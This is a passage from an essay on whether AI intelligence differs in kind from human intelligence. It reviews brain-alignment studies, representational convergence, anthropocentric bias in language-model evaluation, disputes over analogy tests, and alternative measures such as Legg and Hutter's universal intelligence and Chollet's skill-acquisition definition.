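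The second formula has a similar problem, because a difference in speed does not imply a difference in direction. If two cars are on the same road and the faster one starts behind, the gap between them shrinks until it overtakes, and then grows again. Similarly, a machine that developed faster than people but in the same direction would end up far ahead of them on a human scale, as the date claim predicts, and human standards would still apply to it. They would not apply only if the machine developed in a different direction. Dolgikh considers the possibility that machines and humans will develop in the same direction and says that no strong argument supports it, but his own formula doesn't support the opposite view either.

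Dolgikh's argument also concerns machines that do not exist yet. He describes present systems as attuned to their creators' objectives, and *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a plain-language summary of the published article, describes them as learning once and then stopping. He offers little direct evidence about language models. He gave one a scrambled puzzle about whether "bax" is less than "jax", which it could not interpret, and he concedes that such quick experiments have no statistical weight. Even if he is right about the future, that is no reason to drop human standards before machines start to choose their own aims.

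### Language models learn from people

One objection to both arguments is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and might pick up human ways of thinking from it. Pothos and Widdows cite experiments in which chatbots showed biases similar to people's and recognised emotional states. In *Shared Minds*, a narrative review of cognitive science and AI research, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) also challenge the usual sharp divisions between human and artificial cognition. The chatbots' biases are a problem for Korteling and colleagues, who expected machines to be useful largely because they would not share human biases.

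One reply is that a system trained on human text does not have to be human-like. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) borrow the biologists' word *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature experiences it. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its world contains only strings of bits and the correlations between them, even though we think of it as working on proteins. In the same way, they argue, the world of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 consisted of correlations between words and phrases, and it is a mistake to confuse that world with ours.

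ChatGPT also learned from far more text than a child needs to learn to speak. Dolgikh calculates that a person who read one sentence every second for a hundred years would get through less than a tenth of the text used to train its early versions.

Dietrich and colleagues are right that training a model on human writing does not show that it processes the text as humans do. But they are too quick to separate words from the world they describe. People write "umbrella" near "rain" because umbrellas keep rain off, so a system that learns the correlation has learned something about the weather, however indirectly. They also use an old example, GPT-3 from 2020, and many later models learn from images as well as text. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out how far human input produces human-like processing.

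### Similarities between models and brains

Researchers usually have people read or listen to a story in a brain scanner, then give a language model the same text. They fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the numbers inside the model, and test it on a part of the story they held back. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the model's brain alignment.

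Language models do predict brain activity, and *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) reports that they also process language in a similar order to the brain. The study compared the successive layers of language models with successive moments in the brain's response to natural speech. It found a similar sequence in every trained model, including some with quite different designs, but not in untrained models. The resemblance therefore depends on what the models learn, not just on their design.

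Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether brain alignment, or how well a model predicts human brain activity, affects what the model can do. They used scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and of six people reading 11 stories from a radio programme. They retrained three small language models to predict this brain activity badly while staying equally good at predicting words. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the scans in shuffled order, which left the models' brain alignment intact.

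Merlin and Toneva tested both versions on more than 200 datasets by checking how well a simple classifier could extract features such as grammar and meaning from the model's internal state. The misaligned models did significantly worse overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama models but weaker for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055) and varied with the other. They also trained models to predict the scans better, and these models improved at the language tasks.

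The researchers conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. The results fit equally well with a more cautious reading, that models and brains hold some of the same information about language but may use it in different ways. Brains respond to the grammar and meaning of a sentence, so training that removes whatever predicts the brain's response will probably remove some of the grammar and meaning too. The shuffled scans rule out damage from the retraining itself, but not this loss of linguistic information.

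Models become more brain-like as they improve, but only up to a point. A steady increase would be stronger evidence against a difference in kind. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) compared three families of models using brain scans of nine people. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) did reliably worse than those with 3 billion. Beyond that size, there was little further gain up to 14 billion, and in one family the 7-billion model did worse than the 3-billion one. The study of processing order also found that the biggest models levelled off. Many of the leading commercial models are probably much larger than any of these, and the plateau may not extend to them.

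Some of the gain from size may not be real. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes several studies in which larger models matched brains better. But in another study it describes, researchers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the advantage of size shrank or reversed. A model with more internal numbers gives the formula more data for predicting brain activity, which can improve the match even if the model is no more like a brain.

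In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as different AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. If this were true of minds in general, it would count against the view that machine thought will be alien, because machines and people would be converging on the same model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One cause is width, because on several common measures the chance score for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Another is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have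 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have many more chances of a lucky match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that one model's representation of a picture might be paired with the other's representation of an unrelated caption. They recalculated the similarity many times and counted only scores above what the shuffled data normally produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, but the models still matched in which items they placed close together. For example, two models may both place "cello" among the closest items to "violin", but at different distances from it.

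In later work, the verdict depends even more on the choice of measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested dozens of vision and language models and attributed the conflicting conclusions to different criteria of alignment. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the related point that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they capture local or overall structure.

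Similar representations also need not lead to similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently. It compares them to mammal species, which detect edges in much the same way in early vision but plan and act differently. On a common measure of overall similarity, randomly initialised models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, and the study attributes much of the convergence to shared design. However, Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be inflated, so part of the 0.864 may be an artefact.

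*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection as well. It argues that similar internal structures cannot show that two systems represent the same reality without an account of what determines the content of each representation. For example, a map of one town might happen to fit another, but it would still be a map of the first.

This evidence makes it hard to argue that machine intelligence has nothing in common with ours. When processing language, models and brains represent some of the same information and, to some extent, process it in the same order. But the evidence does not cover planning or judgement, and it comes mainly from small groups of people reading or listening to stories, so it cannot show that models and people have the same kind of mind.

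### Whether AI should resemble people

Dietrich and colleagues argue that engineers should not try to close the gap. The reasons people give for building a human-like mind are the challenge, the science, the labour it would save and the wish not to be alone in the universe. Dietrich and colleagues point out that there is no shortage of humans, and they think all these reasons face the same moral problem. A machine with a human-like psychology might be able to suffer and fear death, and a workforce of such machines would be a workforce of slaves.

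They also doubt that "human intelligence" is a clear enough target. People vary widely in memory, imagination and empathy, and someone brilliant at science may be very bad at making decisions. It is also not obvious that human intelligence is general, since people have long failed to live in peace or stop damaging their environment.

They would rather have AI complement people, much as a notebook makes up for a poor memory. For instance, AI systems could help counteract human biases "precisely to the extent that they are not like us". Korteling and colleagues likewise think a mixed team would probably be better and safer than one in which humans and machines share the same biases, but they offer no experiment comparing the two.

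Dietrich and colleagues do want machines to resemble people in one respect, by being good team players. A machine should recognise when a problem is too hard for it, know whom to ask, and care about its colleagues' goals. To do that, it would need a working understanding of human minds.

The moral argument will not persuade anyone who is sure that machines cannot suffer, though Dietrich and colleagues need only a serious risk that they can. The argument from usefulness does not depend on suffering. Neither argument removes the need for human standards. If a machine's job is to explain its reasoning to a surgeon, the surgeon has to judge whether the explanation is good.

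### Standards for machines that differ from people

If machines do differ from people in kind, tests of resemblance would lose most of their value. Dolgikh imagines bringing a modern chatbot to people in the 1960s or 1980s, who might well take it for a human. They would learn that its conversation was convincing, but little about what produced it. He makes the same point about cleaner fish, which have reportedly passed the mirror test of self-recognition that great apes pass, though few people would conclude that a fish is as self-aware as an ape.

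Even if machine intelligence differs in kind, it would still be possible to compare the results that machines and people achieve, because this does not require machines to work the way people do. Korteling and colleagues recommend something close to this, saying that trust in AI should rest mainly on its measured performance. Passengers trust aircraft they do not understand. Korteling and colleagues are also wary of demanding human-style explanations, partly because people often make up their accounts of their own reasoning afterwards.

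Human interests would also remain a standard, and would matter more if Dolgikh is right, because a machine whose aims had drifted from ours would need closer checks on whether it was harming people. Those checks would look at the machine's effects on people, so they would not assume that it thinks like a person.

Under this argument, people could no longer judge how advanced a machine is by how hard its tasks are for humans. The argument also affects the prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence within ten years. Korteling and colleagues expect that by the time a machine can collaborate as a person does, it will already be far ahead of people in many other abilities, so the moment of "human-level" AI will be hard to define meaningfully. Machines would instead overtake people in one ability after another.

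## How human tests can misjudge machines

Most of the tests available for judging whether a machine has overtaken people at something come from teachers and psychologists, who wrote them for people. A machine may fail such a test despite having the ability being tested, or pass without having it.

### Performance and competence

Both mistakes involve the distinction between performance and competence, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines the two terms without mentioning knowledge, so that they can apply to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who copies her neighbour's answers performs well without being competent, while one who knows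 the material but panics in the exam is competent but performs badly.

Psychologists who study people watch for two errors: a person may pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers studying language models look almost exclusively for the first error. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable fear of anthropomorphic bias, which means crediting a machine with human qualities without good evidence. But researchers who guard only against that can fall into anthropocentric bias, applying human standards without good reason and so missing abilities unlike our own. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias.

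One mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability, when something incidental to the test may have caused the failure. An animal may ignore a mark on its face in the mirror test because it doesn't care about the mark. A language model may fail because the test also requires some unrelated skill, or because it has to answer at once, which limits how much computation it can do first. Many models do much better when they can write out their working. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger ones because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal processing, the model's leading answer was "jars", but after more rounds it was "glow sticks", which is correct.

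Memorised answers can also interfere with a machine's use of a method it has learned. In one experiment, a small network learned a general method for clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, but kept making mistakes with new sums until it had lost the answers it had memorised earlier.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a working solution because people solve the problem differently. Suppose a model learns a general procedure for addition that no schoolchild uses. Millière and Rathkopf would judge the procedure by whether it works on sums outside the model's training data. A table of memorised sums would fail that test, even if children learned addition from such tables.

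A machine's defenders could use auxiliary factors to explain away every failure. "Ideal conditions" is also vague, since with unlimited time even blind trial and error will open a combination lock. Millière and Rathkopf limit such excuses by requiring that the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Researchers can often check the first requirement by removing the demand and seeing whether the score recovers. The second is harder to check, and researchers disagree about it in one of the three disputes that follow.

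### Grammar questions and direct probabilities

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the first, they showed the model a pair of sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs", and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the more grammatical one. They repeated each question with the sentences in the opposite order. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so in the second test they skipped the question and checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

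The researchers tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Reading the probabilities directly generally gave better results than asking the models. Some models did hardly better than guessing when they had to answer the question, even though their probabilities showed that they could tell the sentences apart. Anyone who had only asked them would have concluded that they had no grasp of grammar.

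The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models grew. Hu and Frank found the same pattern when models had to predict the last word of a passage and when they solved number puzzles, where the easier method was to choose among set answers instead of producing one. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant in all three areas, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). The exception was a set of trick questions. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the quick answer, even when they only had to choose between the two.

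All 13 were base models, without the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, so a question that confused them might not confuse a chatbot. Hu and Frank could not test closed commercial models because the method needs access to a model's probabilities, and the largest model they tested had learned from text up to September 2022. If the trend with size continues, this handicap should matter less for today's leading systems, but that is an extrapolation.

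The direct method can also make comparisons between models and people unfair. Researchers can't directly measure the probability that a person's brain assigns to a sentence, so they have to ask the person for a judgment. If they compared those judgments with a model's probabilities, only the people would have faced the added demand of answering a question. Hu and Frank avoid this problem by comparing models only with each other.

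### Nested sentences and matched instructions

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", one clause sits inside another. The verb "holds" has to agree with "man", even though the plural "cabinets" comes right before it and the plural "keys" opens the sentence. Many linguists consider the ability to handle such nesting distinctively human.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of a verb. The largest model was close to perfect on short sentences. When the researchers added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets", all four models did worse than chance in one condition, where a singular noun stands between two plural nouns. Guessing would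 be right half the time, so the models were biased towards the wrong form rather than merely unsure.

The title's "unlike humans" is based on an earlier experiment in Italian by some of the same researchers. People also made more mistakes on the long nested sentences, but they still did better than chance.

Andrew Lampinen, another researcher, noticed that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples to make up for this, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that he re-examined the human results. Even after their training, people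 seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

The people had practice and feedback, just as the models had examples. Anyone who discounts the models' success because the examples might have taught them a trick instead of revealing an ability would also have to discount the human success that first made the models look bad.

### Letter strings and a scrambled alphabet

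The third dispute, about analogy, is less settled. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m, because the last letter moved forward by one. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of problem like this, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

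Critics suspected that the model was relying on similar material in its training data. In a *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West changed the order of the alphabet and doubled the interval between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) took this approach more systematically, using 28 scrambled alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. These problems require the same reasoning as before, but the familiar answers are wrong. If e and m swap places, for instance, a b c d should change to a b c m, and i j k l to i j k e.

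On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabets became stranger. The gap between people and models was much smaller on harder problems. When a problem combined three further changes, such as a reversed order and doubled letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 about 20%.

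Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the scrambled alphabet also tests counting. They argue that a solver has to count to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it used them to look up the positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's. Their tables of errors imply that it got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58%. It was wrong on nine of the ten problems that required extending a sequence by a double step, and on those nine it had not used a program to measure the step.

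Lewis and Mitchell answer that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of a scrambled alphabet to see which letter follows it. They had also checked that the models could find the next letter, and GPT-4 did so every time, even for letters out of their usual place. This result is strong evidence against the counting explanation for problems that only require the next letter. It is weaker evidence against that explanation for the double steps that Webb and colleagues also used, where the solver has to keep track of how far to go. Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position, pointing out that people also have to keep track but can look back at the alphabet on the screen.

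Another weakness of Webb and colleagues' comparison is that it removed two handicaps at once. They told GPT-4 without programs to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with programs could reason at length first, and usually did. The improvement may therefore have come as much from the reasoning as from the counting. Either way, something other than a lack of analogical ability was holding the model back, so the result supports their general conclusion better than their specific explanation.

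Webb and colleagues concede that a person would not solve the puzzle by writing a program. Rejecting the result for that reason alone would be mechanistic chauvinism. A better objection is that the method might not generalise. It worked equally well on a second scrambled alphabet that they invented to test this. But Lewis and Mitchell note that it did less well on sorting and repairing sequences, and that nobody had tried it on the symbol alphabets.

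### Newer models and ordinary people

These models are all old by 2026 standards, and no one appears to have published results from the same letter-string test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on the results for GPT-3 to GPT-4 when it describes the human advantage.

Other tests of analogy give mixed results. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a task that combines word meanings with strings of symbols. Claude 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, matched human performance on it, but two other models did not. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that write out their reasoning scored between 83% and 91% on analogy questions, compared with 73% to 78% on deduction questions. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of "far"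 analogies, in which the two cases have little in common on the surface, reports that these remain difficult for current models. These results suggest that models have become good at many analogies but are still unreliable at far ones. They can't show how a current model would perform on a scrambled alphabet.

People are not reliable at remote analogies either. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes a series of experiments from 1980 in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. They had read a story that contained the solution in another form. In one experiment, only 35–43% solved the problem without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved it in one experiment and 76% found at least part of the solution in another. Most of those who failed without a hint could therefore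 make the analogy but did not think of it, so an incidental feature of a test, such as the lack of a hint, can hide human competence too. A machine that misses a remote analogy may also be doing no worse than most people would.

### When a human test flatters a machine

Webb and colleagues remark that mental processes that go together in people need not go together in machines. They use this point to excuse a failure, but it is equally a reason to doubt a success, so we can infer little about a language model from a high score on an IQ test or a professional exam. Scores might still predict how well a machine will work, but someone would have to show this by comparing its scores with its work.

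A machine may also have seen the questions before the test. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to learn when children begin to understand other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Young children expect Sally to look in the box. Some researchers have given language models similar tests and claimed that the models had developed a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) objects that the models' training text probably included the famous test items and their answers. The paper also considers the test too narrow. Psychologists have used some 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, and the Sally-Anne test was designed to show when children reach one step in their development.

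Researchers have ways to deal with contamination, the presence of test items in training data. Webb and colleagues used an older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended four months before Hodel and West published their problems, and it scored about the same as the newer one. They had also invented one of their original tests from scratch, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In these "digit matrices", a solver works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in the missing cell at the bottom right.

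New questions don't rule out shortcuts, however. Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell to other places in the grid, which makes no difference to the reasoning. They also replaced the digits with symbols. For another of Webb and colleagues' tests, in which the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others is the better analogy to it, they varied the order of the two answers:

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
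|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix, last cell empty | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrix, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Digit matrix, another cell empty | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Story analogy, right answer first | 78.3% | 100% |
| Story analogy, right answer second | 78.4% | 72.2% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original matrices but much worse when the empty cell was not the last one. It had no trouble locating the empty cell when asked. But a language model's basic training is to continue a text, which is more like filling in the last cell than the middle one. The drop could mean that the original test overstated GPT-4's ability, or that the altered test added a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Probably both are partly true, but we can't tell from the scores alone. Lewis and Mitchell also made the models answer without working through the problem first, so we don't know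 whether more room to reason would have prevented the drop.

Many of the stories could also be solved by comparing the wording, because the right answer matched the original almost sentence by sentence and the wrong one did not. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right answers to remove the resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. People's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 70%, which suggests that some of them had been relying on the wording too. With only 18 stories, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4's larger drop is due to chance.

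### Recommendations for testing whether AI is human-like

Ying and colleagues also found that many tests of human-likeness poorly reflect how people answer. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and other people's beliefs, and had 117 people answer them. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but only 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would have given 50%. For example, people gave the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but its official label is "unsupportive", so a model that answered as most people do would be marked wrong.

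Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the subjects are a matter of judgment, so the figures do not carry over to, say, mathematics. A low rate of agreement can also mean that people disagree with one another and not that the label is wrong. Either way, a single correct answer is a poor measure of how human a response is. They make five recommendations:

- Compare the system with answers from real people, in samples large enough to trust.
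- Where people disagree, compare the whole spread of their answers with the spread of the system's.
- Record how strongly each person holds a view and how sure they are, instead of forcing a yes or no.
- Start from a theory of the ability and its parts, and design the tasks to fit it.
- Use tasks that resemble real situations, including ambiguous ones.

All this applies to human-like AI, not human-level AI. Ying and colleagues say that copying human mistakes could be counterproductive for proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins. But the advice to use real human data and a clear theory of the ability being tested would improve tests of either kind, though they admit that collecting careful judgments from many people takes time and money. They leave open whether abilities that psychologists have defined for people, such as theory of mind, have the same structure in machines.

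### When a comparison with humans is fair

A fair test makes equivalent demands on people and models, which does not always require identical conditions. Lewis and Mitchell tried giving the models instructions close to those that people had received, including a worked example, but the models did better with a shorter prompt. The researchers therefore used the prompt that worked best for the models. This favoured the models, since nobody tried several sets of instructions on the people, and so makes the models' poor results more convincing. Similarly, if a model may run programs, a fair test would let people use pencil and paper or a computer. To support a claim about jobs, a test should give people and models whatever tools they would have at work.

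People and machines also have to be scored the same way. When GPT-4 with programs declined to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, Webb and colleagues had it try again until it gave an answer, which few exams allow. They had also used their own intuitions to decide which answers to the letter-string puzzles were correct, and many "wrong" answers followed a different but valid rule. Such answers made up 46% of the errors that GPT-4 made with programs and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Because the rates were similar, this probably did little to distort the comparison, but both were better at the puzzles than their scores suggest.

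How a model compares with humans also depends on which people take the test. Lewis and Mitchell's online volunteers did better on the simplest original problems than Webb and colleagues' students. The difference may come from the people or the procedure, but a model scoring between the two groups would be above human level in one study and below it in the other.

Finally, whoever makes the comparison should say why humans are the reference. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that humans are the only proper yardstick for language models, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. Experiments should then determine whether a machine has an ability, whereas a definition that required a brain would rule it out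 in advance. An employer choosing between a translator and a program has a simpler reason to compare them, as does anyone testing the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence within ten years. An engineer checking a program's calculations for a bridge doesn't need a human comparison, because she can check them against the physics.

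## Alternatives to measuring AI against humans

No method for testing intelligence as a whole has a foundation as solid as the physics used to check a bridge. Some computer scientists have tried to base such a test on the mathematics of computation, so that a person, a monkey and a chess program could all take it. Others would keep using human tasks but change what researchers measure in them, or would measure what people achieve with machines instead of testing machines alone.

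### Universal intelligence

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, call tests made for humans "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. They wanted one measure for people, animals and machines. Their full account, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they condensed from a long list of published ones.

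In Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, problem or test fits this form, however the agent works internally.

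An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, added up with a weight for each one:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment and $E$ is the set of all environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

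Some environments have to count for more than others, because equal weights can't be spread over an infinite list. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be wrong on an IQ test. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

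*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as the basis for measuring intelligence. A preference for simple explanations is a rule about what to believe, and it does not obviously imply that success in simple worlds should count for more than success in complicated ones.

### How the description language changes the ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in the simplest and the full reward in the other two. Now suppose somebody writes the descriptions in another programming language, in which the third environment is the easiest to describe and the first is the hardest:

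| Language | Weights of the three environments | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| New | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B in the original language but far less intelligent in the new one, although neither has changed its behaviour.

This effect is limited because a program can translate from one language to the other, so no description needs to grow by more than the length of the translator. In the example, the first environment's description grew by two bits, which cut its weight to a quarter. But even a translator of only 100 bits, about as much data as a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

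Someone could even design a language in which a single 0 stands for chess and every other description begins with a 1. Chess would then carry half the possible weight. Deep Blue would score close to 0.5, and no agent that scored zero at chess could reach 0.5, however good it was at everything else.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on the language. They propose allowing only very simple languages and expect the choice among these to make little difference to highly capable machines. They also say nobody has found an elegant solution. Their measure therefore still has the problem of arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised against a single scale of intelligence, but it makes the choice of weights explicit.

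Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no general method exists for finding $K$. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will eventually stop. Someone who finds a 500-bit description therefore knows only that the complexity is at most 500 bits. Legg and Hutter treat the formula as a definition and leave the test for later. They suggest sampling many environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time, which a computer can calculate.

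Even without exact scores, they can rank some agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score in any ordinary language because it can do only one fairly complex thing. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, since it will find some pattern in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, scores highest. Nobody can build it, because its calculations also need $K$.

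Legg and Hutter don't know where people fall in this order. They point out that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. On this measure, machines might already have surpassed humans without anyone being able to tell.

It is also unclear how much that would matter. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about $10^{-301}$, and a translator's office, with its clients and colleagues, would take far more than 1,000 bits. Nearly all of an agent's score therefore comes from artificial environments with short descriptions. An agent that did well in all of those might also learn quickly in an office, but finding out would require testing it there.

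### Scales of ability and task demand

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had already built a working test on related mathematics. *Universal Intelligence* describes his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two patterns, one moving forward through the alphabet and one moving back, so the next letter is g. The calculation counts running time as well as length, which avoids the problem with $K$. Each question also has one answer with a much simpler explanation than any other, so the choice of language matters less.

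The difficulty of a C-Test question comes from the question itself, whereas examiners usually call a question hard because few people get it right. The C-Test's scale is therefore set before anyone takes the test, and people can then be measured on it. Some people have taken the test, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the solver only observes a pattern and never has to act.

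In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system performs the task it was designed for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what it can do or learn to do, including on problems it has never met. He thinks specialised systems need the first kind and general systems the second. Researchers who use only task-oriented tests may be measuring the developers' ability instead of the system's. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He also warns that when a team picks the test problems for its own system, the average result it reports may be closer to a best case.

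For ability-oriented tests, he considers adapting those psychologists use on people and animals, and calculating difficulty as the C-Test does. He also considers universal psychometrics, a broader programme to find tests that could apply to any kind of subject.

A scale of task demand is appealing mainly because it should allow predictions. If a system reliably solves problems up to level 14, it should solve a new problem at level 12, whereas a list of its past successes doesn't support that prediction. But the prediction holds only if the scale captures everything that makes the task hard for that system. GPT-4, for example, did worse on familiar puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled. A single scale also can't cover a job that requires both spotting patterns and persuading clients, so a general scheme would need a scale for each ability and evidence that the scales together predict performance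 in real work.

A narrow program can also do well on an ability test. Legg and Hutter describe a possible machine that has only separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. It could get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless outside the test.

### Chollet's case for a human frame

François Chollet, the AI researcher whose remark about the sciences prompted Musk's prediction for 2028, sees the same weakness in human tests but reaches the opposite conclusion. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that researchers should keep measuring AI within a human frame but stop measuring skill.

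A person who plays chess well has had to learn it, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A machine's skill is much weaker evidence, because its makers can increase it as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into the program or giving it almost unlimited practice. OpenAI trained a system called Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But when the company let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

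Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar amounts of practice at tasks they weren't told about beforehand, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A fair comparison must also account for how much the tasks differ from anything the systems have met before, since repeating a familiar solution takes little intelligence.

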